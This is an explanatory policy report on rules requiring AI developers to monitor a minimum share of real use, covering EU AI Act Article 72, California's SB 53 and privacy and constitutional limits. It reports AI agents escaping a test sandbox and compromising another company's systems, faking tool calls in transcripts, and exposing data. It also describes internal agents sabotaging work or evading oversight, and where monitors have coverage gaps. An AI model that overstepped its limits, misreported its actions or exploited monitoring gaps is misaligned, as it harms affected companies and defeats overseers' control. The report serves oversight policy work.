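# Minimum coverage requirements for monitoring AI systems in use

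## What a monitoring coverage requirement is

A monitoring coverage requirement is a rule that requires the developer of an AI system to monitor a stated share of the system's real use, or to monitor it at a stated minimum frequency, and to prove that it did. Monitoring here means collecting records of what a deployed system does and having software, another AI model or people examine them. The monitor is the classifier, model or statistical test that checks the records and flags some of them. Coverage is the share of real use that a monitor examined in a given period.

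A monitoring coverage requirement involves more than a monitoring plan, because a firm can file a good plan and then run the monitor on whatever traffic is convenient. Article 72 of the EU's AI Act, for instance, bases the duty to monitor a high-risk AI system after sale on a plan. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) offers outside assessors a prototype rubric with separate grades for whether a team has thought about how to monitor its system and whether monitoring is in place and people regularly use its output.

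In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and compromised the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI has reported that less than 0.1% of its traffic goes unmonitored, but *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) points out that the monitors that read its models' written reasoning did not run on the evaluations involved. Because these were internal tests, a rule about products in use might not have covered them. Such a rule still has to deal with this kind of failure, where overall coverage is high but the dangerous activity is not monitored.

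Outsiders can rarely see gaps in monitoring coverage. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026) looked for signs of compliance across a set of AI incidents and found evidence of continuous monitoring in only 9.4% of them. Firms in the other incidents may have monitored their systems internally without leaving visible evidence. This suggests why a coverage requirement has to make firms prove that they meet it.

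Anyone who drafts a coverage requirement, or judges whether a firm meets one, has to work out whether a regulator can demand coverage at all, how to measure it, and how a firm could reach the required number while defeating the requirement's purpose.

### From record to response

Monitoring begins with a record of the user's prompt, the model's reply and, for an agent (an AI system that takes actions through software tools), each tool call and perhaps the reasoning the model wrote out beforehand. Recording everything is expensive. In *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) imagine a bank whose agents verify new clients' identities and pull their credit histories. They argue that keeping and processing every model call and reasoning step would be impractical, and that the data are held by several companies that don't share them.

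Records can also be missing or false. After the Hugging Face incident, two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, estimated that about 10% of the agents' activity was absent from the transcripts because software containers had reset or runs had ended early. Charnock and colleagues report that faked tool calls affected roughly 7% of the transcripts the evaluators reviewed, so the logged command did not match what the agent had done.

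A monitor then examines all of the records or a sample of them. Network security turned to sampling as its traffic grew, for example by logging one data packet in 1,000. The large AI developers instead screen all public traffic with a lightweight monitor, and a stronger one judges whatever it flags. According to *Exstill* (2026), a paper on AI hardware, Anthropic's lightweight monitor is a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses numbers the model has already computed. According to Srikumar and Nguyen, this kind of design cut the extra computation at Anthropic from 23% to about 1%. It also makes "the monitor examined it" an ambiguous claim, because the stronger monitor sees only a small fraction of the traffic.

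Flags usually pass through filters before a person sees them, which is hard to avoid given the volume. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, observes that detecting trouble in a single agent's transcript differs from raising a usable alarm across millions of them. But a filter can discard a correct flag. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* notes that Anthropic publishes how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks, which are transcripts built to contain harmful actions, but not how many of those flagged attacks pass the later filters and reach a human reviewer.

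Human reviewers are the next bottleneck. Analysts in security operations centres face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false. In the bank example, a reviewer needs to know banking to decide whether an agent's judgement about a client was defensible or discriminatory. Staff may also decide not to act on an alert. A monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious agent activity on June 27, weeks before the Hugging Face breach, but on-call staff saw no need to stop the evaluation, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

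Put as arithmetic, the share of harmful events that end in a response is

captured × examined × flagged × kept by the filters × recognised by a reviewer × acted on,

where each factor is a share of the events that got through the step before. The third factor is the monitor's recall, the share of truly harmful cases it flags when it examines them. A coverage requirement governs the first two factors and leaves the rest alone. Even there it offers less than it seems to, because the formula needs the coverage of *harmful* events, while a firm can only report the coverage of use in general. The two agree if examination has nothing to do with harm. At OpenAI in July they did not agree at all.

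### Before the action or after it

Some monitors examine a record before the action takes effect. OpenAI guards GPT-5's thinking models against biological misuse with a fast topic classifier, followed by a reasoning model that decides whether the user may see the response. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) describes a system in which a small classifier scores the reply at a few checkpoints while the model is still producing it, and the system cuts the reply off if the classifier raises an alarm. The user may have read some of the harmful text by then, so this kind of check may come only partly before the action takes effect.

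Other monitors review transcripts of actions that have already happened. GovAI calls this offline monitoring, and AI companies use it to watch their in-house agents. It causes no delays, and the monitor can read a whole transcript, which may reveal a pattern that isn't visible in any single step. But it cannot undo what an agent has done. In March 2026, an internal agent at Meta exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours before anyone caught it.

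The review delay is the time between an event and its examination. A coverage figure does not measure this delay, so a firm that examines every session a month later reports 100%, the same as a firm that examines every session within a second.

### Three settings

What a monitor looks for depends on where the system works, and a rule written for one setting can make little sense in another.

Hiring software that ranks CVs is a narrow system with high stakes, and the concerns are accuracy and bias. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) mentions applicants who may face discrimination because of their names. A single rejection is almost no evidence of such bias, which shows in rates across groups. The monitor is therefore a statistical test over many decisions, and the important quantities are how many decisions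 the test includes and how often someone runs it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) sets out such a schedule for clinical AI, in which senior clinicians and safety teams review error patterns and cases where doctors overrode the system, weekly or monthly, and again after an incident or a software update.

It can also take a long time to find out whether a narrow system's output was correct. In payments it takes 120 to 180 days. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) tries to make up for this delay with indirect signals, such as shifts in the input data. An employer may never learn whether an applicant it rejected would have done the job well.

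With a general model serving the public, a single conversation can be harmful by itself, for instance when a user gets working help with a biological weapon, so the monitor judges each exchange. The difficulty is more about who holds the records. For example, the language-learning app Duolingo Max runs on OpenAI's GPT-4. The maker of such an app receives its users' data, and the company hosting the model processes it too, although Stein and colleagues note that users and app makers often expect privacy from the host. When someone runs a model with published weights on their own hardware, the developer has no records to examine.

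The third case is AI agents used inside the developer's own company. Employees give the instructions, so the concern shifts from misuse to the agent itself sabotaging its assigned work, evading oversight, or operating beyond its task. These agents may have access to model weights or be able to launch training runs, and they may work under fewer guardrails than the public version. Developers can easily leave gaps in coverage here by accident. A METR staff member's three-week test of part of Anthropic's internal monitoring in March 2026 revealed that it skipped all traffic from outside Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and missed calls to subagents entirely.

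The settings overlap. An agent used by a customer can go wrong because of the customer or on its own, and a monitor built to catch one of these problems may miss the other. OpenAI now runs misalignment monitoring on all tool-using work in the external deployment of Astra, its flagship model, and says this uses significant compute.

### What a rule can fix

A rule can set four different quantities. The clauses in this table are invented.

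| What the rule fixes | Example clause | What a firm could still do |
|---|---|---|
| How often the monitor runs | "at least once every 24 hours" | Run it daily on fifty sessions |
| How much use it examines | "at least 95% of sessions each month" | Examine them weeks after the event |
| How soon it examines them | "within one hour of the session's end" | Leave most sessions out, if the clause binds only those it examines |
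| How often the developer reports results | "a report every quarter" | Report on a monitor that hardly ran |

Guidance tends not to distinguish how often a system is monitored from what share of its use is examined. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) recommends more frequent, more detailed and more comprehensive monitoring for riskier systems, along with a short average time to detection. These recommendations are sensible, but a firm that doubled the frequency and halved the share examined could claim to be following them. A monitor that screens live traffic runs whenever the system is used, so only the share can vary. For the hiring software, frequency and share can vary independently.

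Reporting is the easiest of the four to mistake for monitoring. California's SB 53, a law on the most capable AI models, requires developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of those models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. This sets how often developers report, but their monitoring could run constantly or once a year. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) similarly criticizes the EU's AI Act because developers can generally meet their duties to update risk assessments and technical documentation through periodic reports, which may not let a regulator follow how agents behave.

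### The state of practice

Regulators have few accepted standards to borrow from. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) set out to map the field in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), numbered AI 800-4. The report drew on three workshops from April and May 2025 and on 87 papers released by June of that year. The workshops had 33 federal experts, 26 outside experts and 157 attendees from a NIST consortium. (The report also gives a total of over 250, but these numbers add up to 216.) Two reviewers sorted the statements into themes. Nobody recorded the sessions, so the quotations come from notes and are only near-verbatim. The report catalogues what practitioners worried about in early 2025, but does not survey how much traffic firms monitor.

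The report divides monitoring into six categories:

- functionality: whether the system still works as intended
- operational: whether the service stays consistent across its infrastructure
- human factors: whether outputs are of high quality and the system is transparent to people
- security: whether the system is open to attack and misuse
- compliance: whether it adheres to laws, standards and guidelines
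- large-scale impacts: whether it promotes human flourishing

A rule that requires "monitoring" without saying what must be monitored is nearly useless. A firm that logs the response time of every request has 100% coverage in the operational sense, but it learns nothing about misuse from those logs. In the list above, the hiring software's accuracy belongs under functionality, while public misuse and agents that scheme against their overseers belong under security.

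Many of the gaps practitioners reported bear directly on a coverage rule. One described "a lack of standards to monitor post-deployment monitoring against". Others did not know what to measure or what to do about an anomaly. They lacked reliable correct answers to check outputs against, and their logs were scattered across distributed infrastructure, which makes it difficult even to count how often a system is used. Several mentioned cost. One asked how anyone could trust firms' internal compliance monitoring.

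On frequency, an attendee asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" Rao and colleagues leave that question open, and they define monitoring to include any type of measurement, continuous or not. That broad definition suits a survey of a young field, but in a statute it would let almost anything count as monitoring. NIST's summary, *New Report*, lists how often to monitor as an open question, along with whether monitoring should depend on risk.

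### An invented firm

For example, suppose a firm offers a general AI model to the public and handles 1,000,000 sessions a day, where a session is one continuous stretch of use by one customer. Of these, 10,000 are agent sessions, in which the model can use tools to run code, send messages or change files on the customer's behalf. The other 990,000 are ordinary conversations.

The agent sessions make up 1% of the total, so they barely affect an average over all sessions, but a failure in one can do damage directly, without a person first acting on what the model wrote. A rule can treat them as a stratum, meaning a class of use with its own minimum. The rule must also specify the unit it counts. If the unit is the session, a ten-second question about a recipe and a six-hour coding job count equally.

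## What existing law requires and what a regulator could add

None of the main AI laws in the EU and the United States appears to specify what share of a system's use the developer must monitor, or how often its monitor must run. New York City's Local Law 144 comes closest by requiring a yearly bias audit of hiring tools, but a yearly audit is not monitoring. The other laws set general duties to monitor, minimum periods for keeping logs, and deadlines for reports. A regulator who wants a coverage figure has to add one, and in July 2026 the EU gave up one of the easier ways to do that.

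### Article 72

Article 72 of the EU's AI Act applies to providers of high-risk AI systems, meaning the firms that develop the systems and sell them under their own names. A system can be high-risk because it has a sensitive use listed in Annex III, such as hiring, education or law enforcement. It can also be high-risk if it is a safety component of a product, or is itself the product, and that product is covered by an existing law listed in Annex I and needs an outside safety assessment, as some medical devices do.

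The current wording of the EU AI Act's *Article 72*, published on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to set up monitoring that is proportionate to the technology and its risks. Providers must "actively and systematically collect, document and analyse relevant data" on the AI system's performance for as long as it is in use. The data must also allow them to evaluate whether the AI system still meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which include accuracy and human oversight. The article doesn't specify what percentage of use providers must monitor or how often.

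Article 72 of the EU AI Act is vague, but a regulator could still use its wording. Waiting for complaints is hard to reconcile with the word "actively". The Act's definition of post-market monitoring, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 72* page, says the purpose is to identify any need for immediate corrective or preventive action. A provider that first looks at its records a year later would struggle to claim that its monitoring served that purpose.

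The most useful part is probably the requirement that the data allow an evaluation, because some samples are too small for one. Suppose hiring software passes 30% of men and 24% of women on to an interview (these figures are invented), and the provider examines 100 decisions for each group. The standard error of the difference, which measures how much it would vary by chance from sample to sample, is

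√(0.30 × 0.70 / 100 + 0.24 × 0.76 / 100) ≈ 0.063,

or about 6 percentage points. The gap is also 6 points, so it could easily be luck. With 2,500 decisions for each group the standard error falls to about 1.3 points and the gap is clear. A regulator could argue that the provider with the small sample is in breach of Article 72, even though the article has no number in it. The provider would reply that its monitoring was proportionate, and it is hard to guess who would win.

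A bigger limitation is that the article applies only to listed high-risk uses. The list includes hiring but not general conversation or software development, so the article does not cover most public chatbots and in-house coding agents.

### Logs and the customer's share of the work

A provider can examine only records that exist, and its customers may hold many of them. Three other articles of the Act address these two limits. This description follows the Act's 2024 text.

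Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be capable of logging events automatically, partly to support post-market monitoring. For most systems, it does not specify which events to log. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database, where the log must include the start and end of every use. An inspector could use that log to count the uses and work out what share of them a monitor examined. Article 12 sets no such requirement for hiring software, so an inspector might not be able to count its uses.

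Articles 19 and 26 require the provider and the deployer, the organisation using the system, to each keep the logs it controls for at least six months, unless other law provides differently. This minimum also affects how often a firm needs to examine its logs. If a firm deletes its logs after six months and examines them once a year, about half of the year's records are gone by the time it looks.

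Article 26 also requires deployers to monitor the system according to the provider's instructions for use, pass relevant information back to the provider, and suspend use if they have reason to think the system presents a serious risk. Because the provider writes the instructions, it has considerable influence over how often deployers monitor. Instructions that call for a monthly comparison of pass rates across groups give an employer a clear duty, while instructions that call for "regular review" impose hardly any fixed duty. Providers may not be keen to write the more specific kind, because a product that requires monthly checks is harder to sell.

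### When Article 72 starts to apply

In 2026 the European Union amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July. Sources conflict on how this changed the start date of the monitoring duty in Article 72. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* lists the duty as applicable since 2 August 2026, and treats this as an earlier start than before for AI in products under Section A of Annex I. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) gives December 2027 and August 2028 as the compliance dates for the high-risk obligations.

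Both dates can be traced to the adopted text. The Omnibus postponed only Sections 1, 2 and 3 of the Act's Chapter III, to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. Article 72 is in Chapter IX, so it applies from the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026. The original Act had also delayed the "corresponding obligations" for AI in products until August 2027, but the new wording drops that phrase, which would account for the earlier start date given by Digital Policy Alert.

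But Section 1 of Chapter III contains Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk. The Council of the European Union noted in a working paper on the proposal that no AI system counts as high-risk while Article 6 does not apply. Section 2 contains the requirements against which a provider must be able to evaluate its systems using the data it collects, and that section does not yet apply either. Article 72 has therefore formally applied since August 2026, but it covers no systems until December 2027.

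Many systems will remain outside Article 72 for longer. The Act's high-risk rules apply to a system that was on the market before the relevant date only once its design changes significantly. Under the Omnibus, a system counts as on the market from when the first unit of its type and model went on sale. An employer could therefore buy hiring software in 2029 that Article 72 does not cover, because the provider launched the same design in November 2027. Systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline of 2 August 2030. Most AI products change often, so how much this exemption matters depends on what counts as a significant design change.

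### From binding template to guidance

The monitoring plan that Article 72 requires forms part of the product's technical documentation. The Commission originally had until 2 February 2026 to adopt a template for the plan, with a list of required elements, through an implementing act (a binding rule made under a power in the main law). The Omnibus removed that power. The Commission must now issue guidance, including a template, by 2 September 2027, and the recitals (explanatory paragraphs at the start of the regulation) describe the template as voluntary.

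When the Commission presented the proposal on the AI Act Service Desk, it gave flexibility for businesses as its reason. According to the recitals, providers can then also tailor monitoring to their own organisation. This argument has some merit, because a bank and a maker of surgical robots have little reason to fill in the same form, but it is less clear why a common form couldn't have had room for both.

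The Commission does not appear to have published the guidance yet. The Future of Privacy Forum lists it as forthcoming. If the Commission publishes it on the deadline, providers of hiring software will have three months to use it before their obligations begin.

The old power covered a template and a list of elements, so the Commission could have required every plan to state what share of use the provider would examine and how often. It is doubtful that the Commission could also have required everyone to examine at least 95%, because a minimum level is more than an element of a plan. The EU therefore probably lost only the ability to make providers state their coverage. That would still have been useful, because a regulator could have compared firms' answers and asked those with low figures to explain them. The voluntary template can include the same fields, but a firm that doesn't want to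 give a number can choose not to use it.

The Omnibus may also reduce the records available for monitoring. For AI in products whose own laws protect people equally well, the Commission can limit a range of duties, including those on logging in Article 12 and on keeping logs in Article 19. This power does not cover the monitoring duty in Article 72, so a device maker could still have to monitor its system in full but have a reduced duty to keep the logs it would use to do so.

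### The Code of Practice for general-purpose models

The Act sets separate rules for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind public chatbots. It classifies the most capable as posing systemic risk, and their providers can use the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply. The Commission published the code in July 2025, and signing it is voluntary.

The code's chapter on safety and security calls for signatories to carry out "appropriate" post-market monitoring to find out whether a model's risks are still acceptable. A signatory that builds its own products on the model must also monitor the model in those products. Suggested methods include collecting user feedback, paying outsiders to find faults, watching public forums for signs of misuse, and analysing logs in ways that protect privacy. The code sets no minimum share of sessions for log analysis, which could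 cover all of them, or for forum monitoring, which covers none.

Signatories must give the EU's AI Office an updated report on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when the model has not changed.

According to the recitals of the Omnibus, codes of this kind have "limited legal effect" and do not give firms a presumption that they comply with the Act. The Omnibus also removed the Commission's power to approve a code by implementing act, which would have made the code valid across the EU. The Commission now assesses whether a code is adequate and publishes the result.

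### How a published promise becomes enforceable

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they assess and manage catastrophic risk, including the risk that a model used inside the company gets around the company's oversight. The law sets no minimum for monitoring coverage, but developers must follow the framework they publish, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

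Suppose the invented firm with 10,000 agent sessions a day promises in its framework that a monitor will examine at least 99% of them within 24 hours. It may then miss at most 100 a day. If a software fault leaves 400 unexamined, the firm has broken its framework, and the attorney general can act even though no legislator chose the 99% figure. If the firm had instead promised "robust monitoring of agentic use", it would be hard to show that the same fault broke the framework.

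This gives firms a good reason not to publish numbers. Firms that do publish a number can later lower it, since a developer may change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. OpenAI's claim that less than 0.1% of its traffic goes unmonitored would bind it if the claim were part of its framework. Outside the framework, the main protection is SB 53's ban on materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. That ban could cover a figure that was false when published, but not a true one that the firm later failed to meet.

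A legislature could fix much of this by requiring the framework to include a coverage figure for each main class of use. Firms would still choose the figure.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also relies on published safety frameworks and incident reports. It places an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Such a regulator could at least compare the frameworks and identify which ones lack numbers.

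Illinois's SB 315 is the relevant state measure on annual independent audits. An auditor who tests a developer against its own framework would check whether the monitor ran where the developer said it would, and whether the logs support the developer's figures. The auditor would have no reason to ask whether 99% coverage is enough or whether sessions are the right unit to count. If the framework gives no figures, the audit could confirm little more than that a monitoring process exists.

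### Laws that do set a frequency

Some older EU laws are more specific about timing. *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), on medical devices, sorts devices by risk, from Class I (such as simple bandages) to Class III (such as heart valves). Casus Consulting's *MDCG 2025-10* explains that makers of Class I devices write a surveillance report, while makers of the other classes write periodic safety update reports. Makers of riskier devices must update their reports more often. The Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms, also sets recurring deadlines, with stricter ones for platforms that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

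| Rule | What the firm must do | How often |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 72 | Monitor a high-risk system | No figure |
| AI Act, Articles 19 and 26 | Keep logs | For at least six months |
| Code of Practice | Update the report on its most capable models | At least every six months, with exceptions |
| SB 53 | Review its framework | At least once a year |
| Medical devices, Class I | Update its surveillance report | When necessary |
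| Medical devices, Class IIa | Update its safety report | When necessary, and at least every two years |
| Medical devices, Classes IIb and III | Update its safety report | At least once a year |
| Digital Services Act, most online platforms | Report on content moderation | At least once a year |
| Digital Services Act, largest platforms | Report on content moderation | At least every six months |
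| Digital Services Act, largest platforms | Assess its risks and pay for an independent audit | At least once a year |

The intervals for devices could change because the Commission has proposed revising the device rules, in a document published by the Council of the European Union. Anyone using these figures should check them against the law in force at the time.

These intervals apply to storage, reports, reviews and audits, and none determines how much real use a firm examines. An implant maker must update its safety report every year, whether it has followed up 50 patients or 50,000.

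What these reports must contain is more useful to copy than how often they are due. A periodic safety report has to include sales figures, an estimate of the population using the device and, where practicable, how often people use it. Readers can then judge the number of problems found against a rough total. Platforms' reports on content moderation have to include indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated tools. An AI monitoring report with both usage figures and error indicators would give a regulator more information than anything Article 72 requires a provider to publish.

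Device law also lets manufacturers choose how often to monitor, but they have to state the frequency in their monitoring plan. According to RAPS's *MDCG outlines postmarket surveillance expectations*, EU guidance expects the plan to specify what the manufacturer will monitor, how often and by what methods. The Commission could copy this expectation almost word for word into its guidance on Article 72.

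### Routes to a binding minimum

A legislature can write the minimum into the statute. Every firm then has the same duty, and nobody can object that the regulator lacked the power to create it. But AI products change faster than statutes. The Omnibus took about nine months from proposal to law, which the Future of Privacy Forum describes as swift. A rule that counts sessions could be out of date in that time if customers switch from short chats to agents that run for days. It is probably better for the statute to create the duty to meet a coverage minimum and let a regulator set the unit and the level.

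The regulator would then set these in a binding technical rule, which it can revise without going back to the legislature. The rule can also include the long definitions that a coverage figure needs. The regulator can make such a rule only if the legislature has delegated that power, and the EU has just removed the closest equivalent for Article 72.

The Commission has some related powers. Where standards are missing, Article 41 of the AI Act lets it adopt binding specifications for the requirements in Section 2 of Chapter III, which include logging. It could use these to define what a system must record, which would make it possible to count total use, though not to set the share that a monitor must examine. If the AI Office finds the code for general-purpose models inadequate, Article 56 lets the Commission impose common rules instead. The Commission could also act on AI in machinery, which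 the Omnibus moved under the EU's machinery law. It must add requirements there that reflect several parts of the AI Act, including Article 72, in time to apply by 2 August 2028. However, Article 72 sets no minimum share, and a manufacturer could challenge one that the Commission added on its own.

Standards and guidance require no new legal powers, and engineers who know what is feasible can help write them. Under the AI Act, a firm that follows an official European standard is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers, so firms have a strong incentive to follow it even though it is voluntary. Standards can be slow to arrive, and their late arrival was one reason for postponing the high-risk rules. Guidance is quicker to produce but has less force. The guidance due by September 2027 is still the nearest opportunity to get a coverage figure into EU practice, and a template with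 blanks for the unit, the share examined and the longest review delay would be a decent start.

An approval body can make coverage a condition of entering the market. The firm cannot sell until it agrees, and the body can fit the minimum to each product. In the EU, this is possible for far fewer systems than the term "high-risk" suggests. Outside assessors examine AI in certain regulated products, but among the uses in Annex III, the need for them currently arises only for biometric systems, according to the Omnibus. Providers of hiring software, for example, assess their own systems. Approval also happens before there is any real use to monitor, so someone has to check later that the condition is met.

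The last route is a commitment from a single firm. Under the new Article 75b of the AI Act, a firm under investigation by the AI Office can offer commitments, and the Office can make them binding through a decision it must publish. If the firm breaks them, the Office can reopen the case, fine it, and impose further penalties of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover for each day of delay. Because the firm knows its own traffic, the commitment can set a more precise coverage figure than a general rule could, and the Office doesn't have to wait for new legislation.

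The Office can do this only for systems it supervises, mainly those whose provider also built the underlying general-purpose model, and only when it has reasonable grounds to suspect a breach of the Act. The commitment must help the firm comply with an existing duty, so it cannot be based on Article 72 until December 2027. It also binds only that firm, so competitors could continue to monitor as little as before.

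## What privacy, constitutional rights and technical access put out of reach

The large AI developers already screen their public traffic voluntarily. A law requiring this would face objections that voluntary screening mostly avoids, because many of the relevant rights limit what governments may require. The objections are strongest for conversations with the public and much weaker for the agents a developer runs inside its own company. Developers also have no access to some use of their systems, whatever the law allows.

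### The EU's ban on general monitoring

Intermediary services, such as internet access and social networks, carry or store information that other people supply. Under Article 8 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), nobody may impose on their providers a general obligation to monitor that information or to look actively for signs of illegal activity (Arroyo Amayuelas, 2025, *Art 8 DSA No general monitoring or active fact-finding obligations*).

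The leading case on the earlier version of this ban is *Scarlet v SABAM* (2011), decided by the Court of Justice of the EU. SABAM, a Belgian society that manages composers' rights, complained that customers of the internet provider Scarlet were sharing music illegally, and a Brussels court ordered Scarlet to make this impossible. To comply, Scarlet would have had to find the file-sharing traffic among all its customers' communications, identify the protected works in it, decide which were being shared unlawfully, and block those. The Court of Justice held that this was general monitoring because it meant watching every customer.

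The judges also weighed the order against the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Scarlet would have had to pay the full cost of an expensive, permanent filter. The filter would have systematically analysed all content, identified users by their internet addresses and might have blocked lawful files by mistake. The judges found that the order did not strike a fair balance between copyright and these other interests. This second ground matters more to a legislator, because a new EU regulation could make an exception to Article 8 but could not override the Charter.

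A rule that a monitor must examine 95% of all sessions looks a lot like Scarlet's filter, because it covers nearly every customer, has no end date, and makes the provider pay. A defender of the rule would argue that preventing help with a biological weapon should weigh more than preventing music piracy. A monitor that only flags sessions also blocks no lawful speech.

A drafter could also narrow the rule by limiting the duty to agent sessions and a short list of harms. The recitals of the older directive allowed monitoring obligations "in a specific case", but this duty is probably not specific enough to qualify. In *Glawischnig-Piesczek v Facebook* (2019), the Court of Justice accepted an order to find posts identical or equivalent to one that a court had already ruled unlawful. That order was far more specific than a duty covering a whole class of use. Narrowing the rule probably helps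 more with the balance of rights than with Article 8.

### Whether an AI service is an intermediary

Article 8 of the DSA applies only if the AI service is an intermediary, and lawyers disagree about whether it is. In *Between search and platform*, Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) argue that ChatGPT is a hosting service, one of the DSA's categories of intermediary, because it stores users' prompts and the customised versions of the chatbot they build. In Verfassungsblog's *Beyond Intermediaries* (2026), Bassini and Palumbo reply that the user provides only the prompt and the model generates the answer. The law spares intermediaries from general monitoring because they have no editorial control over what others post, a reason that fits poorly when the company's own model wrote the text. Bassini and Palumbo still favour applying the DSA to such services, for practical reasons. Joan Barata, a law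 professor quoted in Tech Policy Press' *EU Weighs Regulating OpenAI's ChatGPT Under the DSA*, thought ChatGPT fitted none of the law's three main categories.

The European Commission settled part of the question on 31 August 2026, when it designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine. OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet extra duties such as assessing systemic risks (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) note that the 159.1 million people in the EU who use ChatGPT's search function are only some of its users. They regard the status of the chat function as open, but see a case for including it in the risk assessment as a "related system".

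The designation gives the Commission more power to ask how OpenAI manages risk, but it also gives OpenAI a good argument that Article 8 protects at least its search function from a coverage rule. The AI Act wouldn't remove that protection, because its Article 2(5) leaves the relevant chapter of the DSA intact. A drafter could try to avoid the problem by requiring the developer to examine only what the model writes and does, since the user did not provide that information. But an answer usually reveals the question, so a court might not accept the distinction.

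### Necessity and minimisation

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies whether or not the service is an intermediary. A firm needs a legal ground to process personal data, and a statute that requires monitoring can supply one if the statute is proportionate. The firm must also limit the data to what is necessary for the purpose, so a regulator has to ask whether a less intrusive method would work as well.

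How much monitoring is needed depends on the harm. A large enough sample of decisions may be sufficient to detect bias in hiring. If the aim is to catch every user who gets help with a pathogen, the case for examining everything is much stronger, because a 5% random sample would miss about 95% of them. A rule that states the purpose of monitoring for each class of use is therefore easier to defend than one that sets a single percentage without giving a reason.

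Each later step must also be necessary in its own right. Even if the firm is allowed to run a classifier on every conversation, it needs a separate reason to store them all for a year or to let staff read the ones the classifier did not flag.

### When a private search becomes a government search

In the United States, the Fourth Amendment protects people against unreasonable searches by the government. It can apply when the government makes a company search its own servers, but not when the company decides to do so on its own. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court treated drug and alcohol tests by private railways as government searches because federal rules required them after serious accidents.

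*United States v. Ackerman* (2016) shows how this affects online services. AOL's automatic filter flagged one of four images attached to an email as a match for known child abuse material. AOL sent the email to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a non-profit organisation that receives such reports under federal law, and an analyst there opened the email and all four attachments without a warrant. A federal appeals court held that NCMEC was a governmental entity, or at least acted as the government's agent, and that opening the email was a search. The court did not hold that AOL was a government agent, but a developer legally required to search conversations and pass what it found to the police would be closer to NCMEC's position than to AOL's.

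Congress has avoided this problem for child abuse material. Federal law requires providers to report such material when they know of it, but under 18 U.S.C. 2258A(f) this duty does not require them to monitor users or search for it. Courts have relied on this distinction when treating a provider's scanning as a private choice. A coverage rule that made the same scanning compulsory would give defendants a new argument for excluding the evidence, which could make some offenders harder to convict.

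Section 2258A(f) limits only its own section, so it doesn't stop Congress from requiring monitoring in another law. A compelled search can also be lawful. In *Skinner* the Court upheld the railway tests because their purpose was safety. But in *Ferguson v. City of Charleston* (2001) it ruled against a public hospital that tested pregnant patients for cocaine and gave the results to police. A coverage rule would be easier to defend in court if it served product safety, sent the regulator counts instead of conversations, and left the detection of child abuse material to the existing law. A developer that chose its own coverage figure, as under California's SB 53, would also look less like a government agent than one whose figure the government set.

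### Compelled reports

Requiring companies to report the results raises a First Amendment issue, because the amendment limits the government's power to make companies speak. A California law required large social media companies to tell the state twice a year whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech and disinformation, and what they did about such content. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court held that these requirements were probably unconstitutional because they made companies express views on controversial matters.

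A report that a monitor examined 9,940 of 10,000 agent sessions within a day expresses no such view. A firm could still challenge the requirement as compelled speech, but the state would have a much stronger defense than California had. A rule that also required firms to report how many conversations contained "disinformation" would repeat California's mistake. The safest figures to require are counts of sessions, examinations and flags, with any harm categories based on conduct, such as breaking into computers.

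### The developer's own agents

Most of these objections are weaker when the developer monitors agents that its own staff use. The developer isn't storing information for the public, and an AI agent has no recognised right to privacy. Employees do have privacy rights, and both their prompts and the customer files an agent opens can be personal data under the GDPR. The developer can address this by notifying staff and limiting who reads the logs.

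The firm also has rights when the government wants to see those logs. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that made hotels show their guest registers to police on demand, because it gave owners no chance to seek neutral review first. The hotels had not challenged the duty to keep the registers. A rule can therefore require firms to keep monitoring records with little constitutional risk, but it should let a firm contest a demand for them before facing a penalty.

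| Objection | Conversations with the public | The developer's own agents |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on general monitoring (EU) | Serious if the service is an intermediary | Does not apply |
| Data protection (EU) | Applies to prompts and replies | Applies to staff prompts and to personal data the agents handle |
| Fourth Amendment (US) | Serious if the law compels a search for evidence of crime | Affects how inspectors get the logs |
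| First Amendment (US) | Serious if reports must define disputed kinds of speech | Weak against counts of agent actions |

The law restricts monitoring requirements least for internal agents, whose failures could be among the most serious. A regulator worried about litigation could begin with these agents and add public use later.

### Use the developer cannot see

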